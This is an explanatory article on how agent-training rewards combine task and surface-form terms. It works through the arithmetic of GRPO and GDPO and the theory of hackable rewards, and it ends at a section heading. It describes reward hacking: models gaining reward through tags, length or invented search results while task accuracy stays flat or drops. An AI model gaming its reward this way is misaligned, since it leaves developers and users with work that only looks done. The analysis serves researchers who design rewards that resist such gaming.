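# Combined rewards with surface-form terms in agent training, and how to tell whether they reward the task

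## What a combined reward is and how surface form enters it

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as a search engine, as well as writing text. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many training runs use a combined reward, which adds or multiplies several scores, one for whether the agent did the task and others for the tags, length or style of what it wrote. Developers usually have sensible reasons for the extra scores, but a model can generally raise them more easily than it can get better at the task, so the combined reward may rise while the work gets no better.

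### The training loop

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a question whose answer the developers already know. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy makes several separate attempts at the prompt, each called a rollout. A rollout is a piece of text for a chatbot, and for an agent it also includes the tool calls and what the tools returned.

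*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, and its procedure is typical. The model writes until it closes either a search tag or an answer tag. After a search tag, the software extracts the query, runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. After an answer tag, the rollout ends. If the software finds neither, it inserts a message that the last action was incorrect, and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit on actions.

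A scoring procedure then gives each finished rollout a reward. A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training methods convert it into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update makes that rollout more or less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, does this by comparing rollouts on the same prompt. With *G* rollouts and rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

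$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one rollout out of four earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) in the successful rollout more likely and those in the others less likely, within limits that keep any single update small. When all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

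This formula uses only the total reward, so a rollout that outscores its group by closing its tags properly is reinforced in the same way as one that outscores its group by finding the right answer.

### Task terms, surface terms and reward hacking

The task term is the part of a reward meant to measure whether the agent did the task, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one or running its code against tests. A surface term is a part computed from the output's surface form. Surface form means the properties, such as length, tags, headings, lists and word choice, that a reader or program can identify without judging whether the agent did the task.

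Both kinds of term stand in for something the developers cannot score directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses *r*\* for the objective developers have in mind, *r̃* for the reward they train on, and "proxy gap" for the difference *r*\* − *r̃*. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that moves the model towards outputs that maximise *r̃* while *r*\* gets worse. A looser usage, in which reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure, fits surface terms better because a model can learn to produce perfect tags without getting any worse at the task.

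In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also trained models to search, with one pair of tags for queries and another for the returned documents. Some rollouts contained document tags but no query, because the model had made up its own search results. The researchers then changed the format rules to forbid documents without a search, one of several constraints they tightened as such behaviour appeared.

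### The DeepSeek-R1 reward

Many of these rewards follow a template from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, followed in September. It describes how the company trained an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, on two equally weighted scores. The accuracy reward checked a mathematical answer against the known result, or ran code against test cases. The format reward rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between set tags, so that people could find and study it. At every step the model produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The easy surface term evidently did not stop the model from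 improving at the task, but this result does not show whether the format reward helped.

By March 2025 researchers had applied the recipe to search agents, but they treated the format reward differently. Jin and colleagues dropped it and trained on answer correctness alone, while Song and colleagues kept it as a 2-point penalty for broken format, alongside an answer score from 0 to 1. The two-part design remains in use. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, trained a search agent on answer correctness plus a format term worth at most 0.2 points, so a wrong answer in valid format still earns 0.2.

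### Why developers add surface terms

The most practical reason to reward form is parsing. Software has to find the query before it can run a search, and many tool interfaces accept a call only as JSON, a strict notation for structured data in which one missing bracket can make the message unreadable. Form is part of the task in such cases, because a call that can't be parsed doesn't run, however well the agent chose the tool.

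The box that DeepSeek asked for around a mathematical answer is a weaker case, because the grading program depends on it but a person would understand the answer without it. Tags around the reasoning are weaker still, since the answer is just as correct without them.

When the task requires a particular form, the task term often already penalizes bad form. If a malformed search call never runs, the model gets no documents and will probably answer incorrectly if the question needed them. If the answer is outside its tags, the grader has nothing to compare. Jin and colleagues say they left out the format reward because their model already followed the structure well. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports a similar finding by Hu and colleagues, whose models quickly learned the desired format from accuracy rewards and a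 well-designed prompt. The survey concludes that explicit format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases and may invite reward hacking.

Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They began with a short stage, on 350 questions, that gave a reward of 0.5 for making at least one search, 0.5 for correct format and nothing for the answer. When they skipped this stage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, it answered every question without searching. A reward for correct answers cannot teach a model to use a tool that it never tries. The two findings are compatible if the value of a surface term depends on what the starting model already does. In that case, it would also be sensible to remove the term once the model has learned the behavior, as Song and colleagues did with the search reward in their second stage.

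Another reason for using these terms, mostly those based on length, is to save computing time. Every token takes time to compute, and reasoning models write many of them. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero up to 32,768 tokens per rollout at first and 65,536 later. The length rewards that Zhang and colleagues collect include some for hitting a requested length and some for brevity that does not sacrifice accuracy. Yu and colleagues used a penalty that grows linearly once a response passes a set maximum. Yeo and colleagues tied the reward to correctness, favouring concise reasoning when the answer is right and longer reasoning when it is wrong, since a failed attempt may have needed more work. Unless the user asked for a given length, these terms adjust the reward for the computation the agent uses and do not measure the task.

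The remaining reason to add a surface-form term is to make the output easier to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the term kept the language consistent, whereas without it the language grew steadily more mixed during training. With the term, results in mathematics held up and results in coding fell slightly. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read, and a style term like this can be legitimate even if it lowers task performance.

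Style can also affect what readers believe. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that the format reward leads the model to write out a "thought process" in a humanlike tone, which may make users think the text mirrors the steps the model actually takes.

Much surface form merely accompanies good work. Careful reports often have headings and thorough answers are often long, which may lead a developer to reward headings and length. But the pattern held among writers who weren't rewarded for headings. A model that is rewarded for them can add one in a few tokens, whether or not the section beneath it is any good.

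### Surface form without a surface term

A reward with no surface-form terms can still depend on surface form. Open-ended work such as writing or advice often has no known answer to check against, so developers use a reward model, which is trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and then scores new responses. Others use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses directly. Wang and colleagues explain that a reward model has to reduce many considerations to one number, and that this best preserves features that were both associated with approval in the training data and easy to learn, such as an authoritative tone, formatting or length. An LLM judge inherits the biases of its underlying model.

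DeepSeek took precautions against this when it built a reward model for helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses comparable across the dataset, so that length alone would not predict the preference. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training against this reward model, the reward still kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. The paper does not identify the feature that the model exploited, so the case is evidence of reward hacking against a learned score, but only possibly of hacking through surface form.

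Rule-based task terms look safer, but many of them compare strings. The two standard measures for question answering appear in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer, which researchers call the gold answer, and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer), which comes to

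$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the gold answer}}$$

Song and colleagues used this formula as their answer reward. They also tried cover exact match, which gives full credit to any answer that contains the gold answer. The table shows all three measures for a question whose gold answer is "New York City".

| Answer | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Cover exact match |
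|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NYC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New York City in the United States | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| New York City or Boston | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mexico City | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

"NYC" is correct but scores zero on all of them. The third answer is also correct, but exact match gives it zero. With "the" dropped, it has six words, three of them shared, so its F1 is 6/9. F1 ranks both of these correct answers below one that names two cities without choosing between them, and it ranks "NYC" below a city in another country.

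People lose points this way too. On SQuAD, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough". In *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, human testers lost credit for writing "0" where the reference had "zero". SQuAD compares each answer with several references and takes the best score, which helps when the answer's wording is among those listed.

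These inaccuracies are small in an evaluation, but a string match used as a reward also shapes how the model writes. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with each measure as the answer reward and scored the resulting models on three test sets by cover exact match. The average score was 60.6 after training on F1, 59.5 after training on cover exact match and 39.7 after training on exact match. Training on cover exact match often produced long responses that contained the right answer among extraneous material, as one would expect from a measure that checks only whether the answer is included.

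The low figure for exact match may reflect one training run going badly as much as the strictness of the measure, because the exact-match model trailed the F1 model by much more on one dataset than on another. It scored 62.0 against 65.4 on HotpotQA, but 29.0 against 63.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Those two datasets supplied all the training questions. The rewards also differed in scale, since a wrong answer received −1 under exact match and at worst 0 under F1.

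Surface form can affect the training update even after the reward is set. In the version of GRPO that Zhang and colleagues describe, the update divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. It therefore reinforces correct rollouts more per token when they are short, and penalizes wrong rollouts less per token when they are long. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and removed the division.

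## What the arithmetic shows about sums, products and conditions

A developer with one score for the task and another for form must combine them into a single number. Most combined rewards add the scores, multiply them, or count form only when the task score is high enough. This choice determines how far the task score can fall before a better form score no longer makes up for it. GRPO then rescales the combined reward within each group of rollouts, which can undo a careful choice of weights.

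### Sums, products and thresholds

A weighted sum multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much task score good form can replace. If the task has weight 1 and form has weight 0.5, perfect form makes up for losing 0.5 points of task score, however good or bad the work was to begin with. A rollout that fails the task completely but has perfect form gets 0.5, while one that gets 40% of the task right with a form score of zero gets only 0.4.

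To prevent such reversals, the surface terms together must be worth less than the smallest difference in the task term. If the task term is pass or fail and worth 1 point, surface terms worth less than 1 point in total keep every success above every failure. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero's accuracy and format scores equal weight, so if both ran from 0 to 1, a right answer without the reasoning tags tied with a wrong answer that had them. *R1-Searcher* subtracted 2 points for broken format, so a perfect answer in broken format scored 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong answer in valid format scored at least 0. When the task term has many levels, as word-overlap F1 does, even a small surface term will outweigh some differences in answer quality.

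When a reward multiplies its terms, the ranking of two outputs depends on the ratios between their scores, not the differences. Suppose an LLM judge grades reports against a rubric, and the developer multiplies the grade by a style factor between 0.7 and 1.0. A report with a rubric score of 0.6 and a style factor of 1.0 gets a reward of 0.60. A better report, with a rubric score of 0.8 and a style factor of 0.7, gets only 0.56, because its rubric score is 1.33 times as high but the other report's style factor is 1.43 times as high. Style can reverse the order of any two reports whose rubric scores differ by a ratio of less than 1.43.

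A product is not a condition, although people may mistake it for one because it gives no reward for style when the rubric score is exactly zero. If a judge gives 0.2 for a token effort, a higher style factor still raises the reward. The product also rewards style more as the work improves. Raising the factor from 0.7 to 1.0 adds 0.06 for a report with a rubric score of 0.2, and 0.27 for one with a score of 0.9. Multiplying has the effect of a condition only when the task term is pass-or-fail, because failures then get 0 and successes get their style factor.

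A conditioned term has an explicit threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, define it for an easy term *e* and a harder term *h* in a way that comes to

$$c = e \times [\,h \ge t\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the harder term reaches the threshold *t* and 0 when it falls short. (This is a different Liu from the one whose group removed GRPO's division by length.) The developer then adds this term to the others as usual. Below the threshold *t*, form earns nothing. Above it, the two terms add up again, and form can once more make up for worse work. The table compares the formulas for five rollouts, with form at half the weight of the task and a threshold of 0.7.

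| Task score | Form score | Weighted sum | Product | Conditioned on task ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 1.15 |

Under all three formulas, the rollout with a task score of 0.7 gets a higher reward than the one with 0.8. The conditioned reward doubles between task scores of 0.6 and 0.7, so a small judging error near the threshold has a large effect on training.

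Both problems shrink if the threshold is at the top of the task scale. Liu and colleagues set it there in a coding reward whose task term is the share of test cases a program passes. Their length term adds reward only when the program passes every test, so a short program that fails one test gets no credit for being short.

The condition can also be reversed, so that a surface feature decides whether a judged score counts. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images on three scores: the share of a caption's claims that are correct and useful, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and an LLM's grade for its language. The language grade counts only if the caption's length, relative to the reference, falls within a set band. They set both an upper and a lower limit because a model can pad a caption to cover more or trim it to make fewer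 mistakes. They argue that a penalty proportional to length would push captions towards the reference length too early in training. But a caption outside the band keeps its other two scores, so padding still raises the total reward if the extra coverage is worth more than the language grade.

### The CAS reward, case by case

The search agent in *CAS* learned from a reward that looks more elaborate than a weighted sum. Zhu and colleagues start with 1 point for an exact match with the gold answer and 0 otherwise. They then add a format term with two branches, scaled by *s* = 0.2:

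$$r = \text{acc} + s\left[-\text{acc}(1-\text{valid}) + (1-\text{acc})\left(\text{valid} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ans}\,(1-\text{valid})\right)\right]$$

Here acc is 1 if the answer is correct, valid is 1 if the format is fully valid, and ans is 1 if answer tags are present. Each is 0 otherwise. The formula has five possible results.

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format | 1.0 |
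| Correct answer, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format but with answer tags | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, neither | 0 |

Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, by at least 0.6. Zhu and colleagues explain the deduction for correct answers as a way to prevent reward hacking, and the credit for wrong answers as a signal that guides the model towards the format. Multiplying out the brackets gives

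$$r = (1-s)\,\text{acc} + s\,\text{valid} + \tfrac{s}{2}(1-\text{acc})(1-\text{valid})\,\text{ans}$$

Apart from the half credit for answer tags, this reward is a weighted sum, with 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, because deducting 0.2 for bad format on a correct answer is equivalent to adding 0.2 for good format. The worst correct answer scores 1 − *s* and the best wrong answer scores *s*, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one when *s* is below 0.5, as it is here.

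"Correct" here still means an exact match, so "NYC" for "New York City" earns at most 0.2.

### What GRPO does to the weights

How strongly training acts on the differences between rollouts depends on how their rewards are normalized as well as how they rank. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts all fail the task but two are well formatted, a form weight of *w* gives rewards of *w*, *w*, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both *w*/2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether *w* is 0.1 or 1.

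The same thing happens whenever the task score is equal across the group. If every rollout has task score *T* and rollout *i* has form score *f*_i, then

$$A_i = \frac{(T + w f_i) - (T + w\bar f)}{w \,\text{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\text{std}(f)}$$

Both *T* and *w* disappear. Giving format a small weight therefore doesn't limit its effect on prompts where every rollout fails, because the update can then reinforce only format.

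Such groups are common on hard prompts. If the model succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, a group of five, the size Zhu and colleagues used, has a 59% chance of containing no success (0.9⁵). For a group of 16, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the chance is 19%. On easy prompts every rollout may succeed, and format differences again produce full-size advantages. This is less worrying because the developer presumably wants the better formatted of two correct answers.

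The weight does matter in groups that mix successes and failures. The next table gives the advantages for a group with one rollout of each kind, where a right answer is worth 1 point.

| Rollout | Sum, form weight 0.1 | Sum, form weight 1 | Form conditioned on success, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Right, badly formatted | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, well formatted | −0.90 | 0 | −1.00 |
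| Wrong, badly formatted | −1.09 | −1.41 | −1.00 |

A right answer in bad format gets no reinforcement when the form weight is 1, but with a weight of 0.1, right answers get much more reinforcement than wrong ones, as the developer intended.

Rewarding form only when the task succeeds removes the problem in groups where every attempt fails. All four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the reward gives no signal. But a conditioned term can't teach a form that the model needs before it can succeed, such as the searching that Song and colleagues had to reward separately.

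A product gives no such protection when the task score is graded. If four weak reports each score 0.3 on the rubric, and two have a style factor of 1.0 and two have 0.7, the rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.21. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this to correct a bias related to question difficulty. In the example of four failures, the advantages become ±*w*/2, so a form weight of 0.1 gives ±0.05 and a weight of 1 gives ±0.5. The size of the advantages then depends on the weight again, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the model trained this way never learned the format.

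### Normalizing each term separately

Another objection to GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, is that it discards information when a reward has several terms. They consider two rollouts and two terms that are each worth 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If one rollout totals 0 and the other 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (They divide by *n* − 1 for the standard deviation. Dividing by *n*, as in the other examples here, gives −1 and 1.) They argue that a rollout that satisfies both terms should be reinforced more strongly than one that satisfies only one.

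Ye and colleagues extend the point to scores that can take any value. Under GRPO, with the rest of the group held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the sum of its scores, because they are added before normalizing. A caption with 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for coverage gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. This isn't always a fault. If the weights reflect what the developer thinks each term is worth, rollouts with equal totals are equally good. It is a bigger problem for surface terms, where the weights are usually guesses and a point gained for tags may offset a point lost for a wrong answer.

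GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each term within the group before adding. For rollout *j* and terms 1 to *n*,

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

GDPO then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation plus a small constant. This normalization keeps the advantages from growing as developers add terms. Before this normalization, totals of 0 and 1 give ±0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41, so GDPO distinguishes the two cases.

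GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts that each total 1, the first two by satisfying one term and the third by satisfying the other. GRPO gives each an advantage of 0. They write that GDPO would give non-zero values, but it does so only if the developer gives the terms different weights. With equal weights the advantages are still 0, because the second term is 1 minus the first, so its normalized scores are the first term's with the signs reversed, and the two cancel.

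GDPO also has a drawback for surface terms. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation gives every term that varies within a group a variance of 1, including an easy one that the developer meant to be minor. In the tool-calling reward from Liu and colleagues' tests, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. A plain sum lets correctness vary up to six times as much as format, and GDPO removes this difference. Lowering the format reward to 0.1 points likewise has no effect under GDPO. The four rollouts in the last table would get 2, 0, 0 and −2, the same pattern as a sum with a form weight of 1. To keep format minor, the developer has to apply the 0.1 after normalization, as the weight *w*_k, which gives 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1.

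Normalizing each reward separately before summing also penalizes rare formatting errors heavily. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, that 15 are well formatted, and that the one badly formatted rollout is correct. With equal weights, its correctness contributes +1 and its format −3.87, for a total of −2.87. A wrong, well-formatted rollout gets −0.74, so training would push hardest against a correct answer. Summing the rewards first and then applying GRPO gives both rollouts −0.88, which is better but still penalizes the correct answer as much as the wrong one.

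On prompts where every rollout fails, GDPO is the better of the two. The task term doesn't vary there, so it adds nothing, and if half the rollouts are well formatted, the advantages are ±*w* instead of ±1. The batch-wide normalization partly reverses this reduction. For example, if *w* = 0.1, format is split evenly in every group, only a tenth of the groups contain both successes and failures, and format and success are unrelated, then the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.33. Dividing by it turns ±0.1 into ±0.30. If no rollout in the batch succeeds, the advantages return to ±1. The weight is therefore least effective early in training on hard tasks, when developers may most want it to work.

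Liu and colleagues report that a model often maximizes an easy term whatever its weight, and they recommend conditioning that term on the harder one. Under GDPO, conditioning the format term on success changes the four advantages from 2, 0, 0 and −2 to 2.73, 0.42, −1.58 and −1.58. The right answer in bad format gets some reinforcement again, at 0.42, and good format no longer helps a wrong answer, which gets −1.58 in either format.

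### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning had a theory of harmless extra rewards long before anyone trained language-model agents. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards along the way to help an agent learn. Their result concerns an agent that moves between states. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds for each move from state *s* to state *s*′ the reward

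$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any policy that was optimal before the addition is still optimal after it, and no new policy becomes optimal.

The proof for a finite episode is a matter of adding up. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over *T* moves from *s*₀ to *s*_T, everything in between cancels:

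$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \gamma^i \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given start. This holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that final states in finite episodes must have a potential of zero.

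A simulated cyclist that earns a point for every metre it rides towards a goal, and loses nothing for riding away, can collect points forever by riding in circles. If the reward instead comes from changes in a potential equal to minus the distance from the goal, with γ = 1, the cyclist loses exactly as many points riding away as it gains riding back. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that were not based on a potential in this way.

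For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is a move. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the common arrangement in which only the finished output earns a reward and γ is 1. A potential-based term must then add up to the same amount for every output to a given prompt. A bonus for tags or headings in the final text is meant to reward some outputs more than others, so it cannot be potential-based and the guarantee does not cover it.

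A developer could build a format term that does qualify, for example by adding 0.2 when the model closes its reasoning tag and subtracting it at the end. Under GRPO, which uses only each rollout's total reward, this term would have no effect, because every rollout in the group would gain the same constant and subtracting the group mean would remove it.

Song and colleagues' bonus for making at least one search is a one-time milestone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus cannot grow through repetition but can still change which attempts score higher. Bonuses for every step, such as a reward for each search call, are riskier because they can favor attempts that go on longer or put off finishing.

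A surface term can fail the test without being harmful. *Robusta* (2021) restates the other half of the theorem: for any extra reward without the potential form, there exist some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal after the addition was optimal before it. The environment and task reward at hand may not be such a pair. For example, a policy that always gives the right answer in the right format maximizes both accuracy and the sum of accuracy and format, so at least one optimal policy remains optimal after the format bonus is added.

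The theorem is also limited because models in training are far from ideal policies. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right with long reasoning and 50% with short reasoning, and short reasoning gets a bonus of 0.2. Long reasoning then earns 0.60 on average and short reasoning earns 0.70. A model that can work only in these two ways gets more reward for the less accurate one, even though a perfect policy might answer every problem correctly in a few words.

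### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare whole rankings of policies instead of only the best ones. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true reward of policy π and *J*₂(π) for its average training reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

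If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the training reward can never lower the true one.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 to the owner and the training reward leaves out the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable. If it leaves out the bedroom as well, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. A training reward that counts the rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together then count for more than the kitchen in training but less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer may overlook details as long as they don't together outweigh any detail that the reward includes. This resembles the rule for weighted sums, that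 all the surface terms together must be worth less than the smallest difference in the task reward.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model samples its outputs from a distribution, and the condition for two rewards to be unhackable is then much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes an open set, meaning roughly that some policy can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

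The reason is that a policy's average reward is linear in the probabilities of its outputs. For a single prompt, it is the sum of each output's reward times its probability. Training can move a little probability from some outputs to others. In the space of possible changes, those that raise the true reward lie on one side of a flat boundary, and those that raise the training reward lie on one side of another. Unless both rewards have the same boundary and rise on the same side of it, some change raises one reward and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, as a special case of a result about the gradients of the two average rewards.

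This explains how the CAS reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one and still be hackable. Suppose one policy always includes answer tags, is right 40% of the time, and independently gets the full format right half the time. Its average reward is 0.45. A second policy is right only 35% of the time but always has valid format, and it averages 0.48, so the less accurate policy earns more. Even a policy that is never right can earn more than one that sometimes is. Perfectly formatted wrong answers average 0.20, while a policy with 10% accuracy, answer tags and otherwise invalid format averages 0.17.

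If the surface-form term is added only when the answer is right, a less accurate policy can still outscore a more accurate one, but only when their accuracies are fairly close. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and good form adds 0.2 to right answers only. A policy with accuracy *a* then averages between *a* and 1.2*a*. A policy with 40% accuracy can score lower than one with 35%, but never lower than one with less than 33.3%, and a policy that is never right scores zero.

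Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is drastic. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds among near-optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, they prove that some unhackable training reward always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needed. This condition fails only in the degenerate case where the policies' behavior varies along a single line.

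It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real language models. It assumes a finite number of states, which a limit on output length provides. It also assumes that the policy can change in every direction. A neural network probably can't, because it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, and a change that makes one output more likely affects many others. For infinite sets of policies without this freedom, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable pair and one that does not, and they leave the general question open.

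Skalse and colleagues also call their own definition "arguably too strict". Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach that pair. The pair also counts if the training reward's mistake is to underrate the better policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts instead from the intuition that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the training reward leads to low true reward. By that standard, a hackable reward may be perfectly usable. Skalse and colleagues agree that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they suggest allowing for small disagreements or asking how likely training is to reach a misranked policy.

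The set of policies can also be very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the paper's training reward, and proves that the training reward and the true reward are unhackable on that pair. A developer who has a model from before training and one from after it can similarly ask whether combined reward rose while task performance fell. The developer can answer this by measuring both models, without a theorem about all possible models.

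## Training experiments that compare ways of combining terms

Researchers can use arithmetic to predict a single update, but not what a model will have learned after hundreds of them. To find that out, they train copies of one model on the same prompts and change only how the reward combines its terms. If a difference between the copies persists across repeated runs, the change in the reward caused it for that model and task, though the result may not carry over to others. Most of the models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks end after one response, and most of the researchers were testing their own methods.

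### Format and correctness in tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO, which normalizes each reward term separately before adding them, on a tool-calling task from the earlier ToolRL project. The model reads a request and a list of tools, then writes its reasoning, tool calls and reply inside set tags. It gets 1 point for format if every required part is present and in order. The correctness score ranges from −3 to 3 and measures how closely the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match those in a reference call.

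They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (1.5B and 3B) on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. They repeated each run five times and tested the trained models on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
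| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though at 3B it led by only 0.6 points on format. Every model did badly on the part of the benchmark closest to agent work, where a task takes several turns of tool use. The 3B model got 3.1% of these tasks right after GRPO and 4.6% after GDPO.

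The model trained without the division never used the correct format, yet it was only about a point less accurate than the ordinary GRPO model, so the benchmark could evidently still parse its tool calls. On this task, a model could get much better at choosing tools and filling in parameters without learning to use the required tags. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the format reward could vary by only 1 point and the correctness reward by 6, so without the division the updates contained little signal about format.

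That difference in range also complicates the main comparison. Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's success to its keeping distinctions between rollouts that GRPO loses, but GDPO also gives format a much larger share of the update. The tool-calling experiments did not include a GRPO run with a heavier format weight, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Length against accuracy in mathematics

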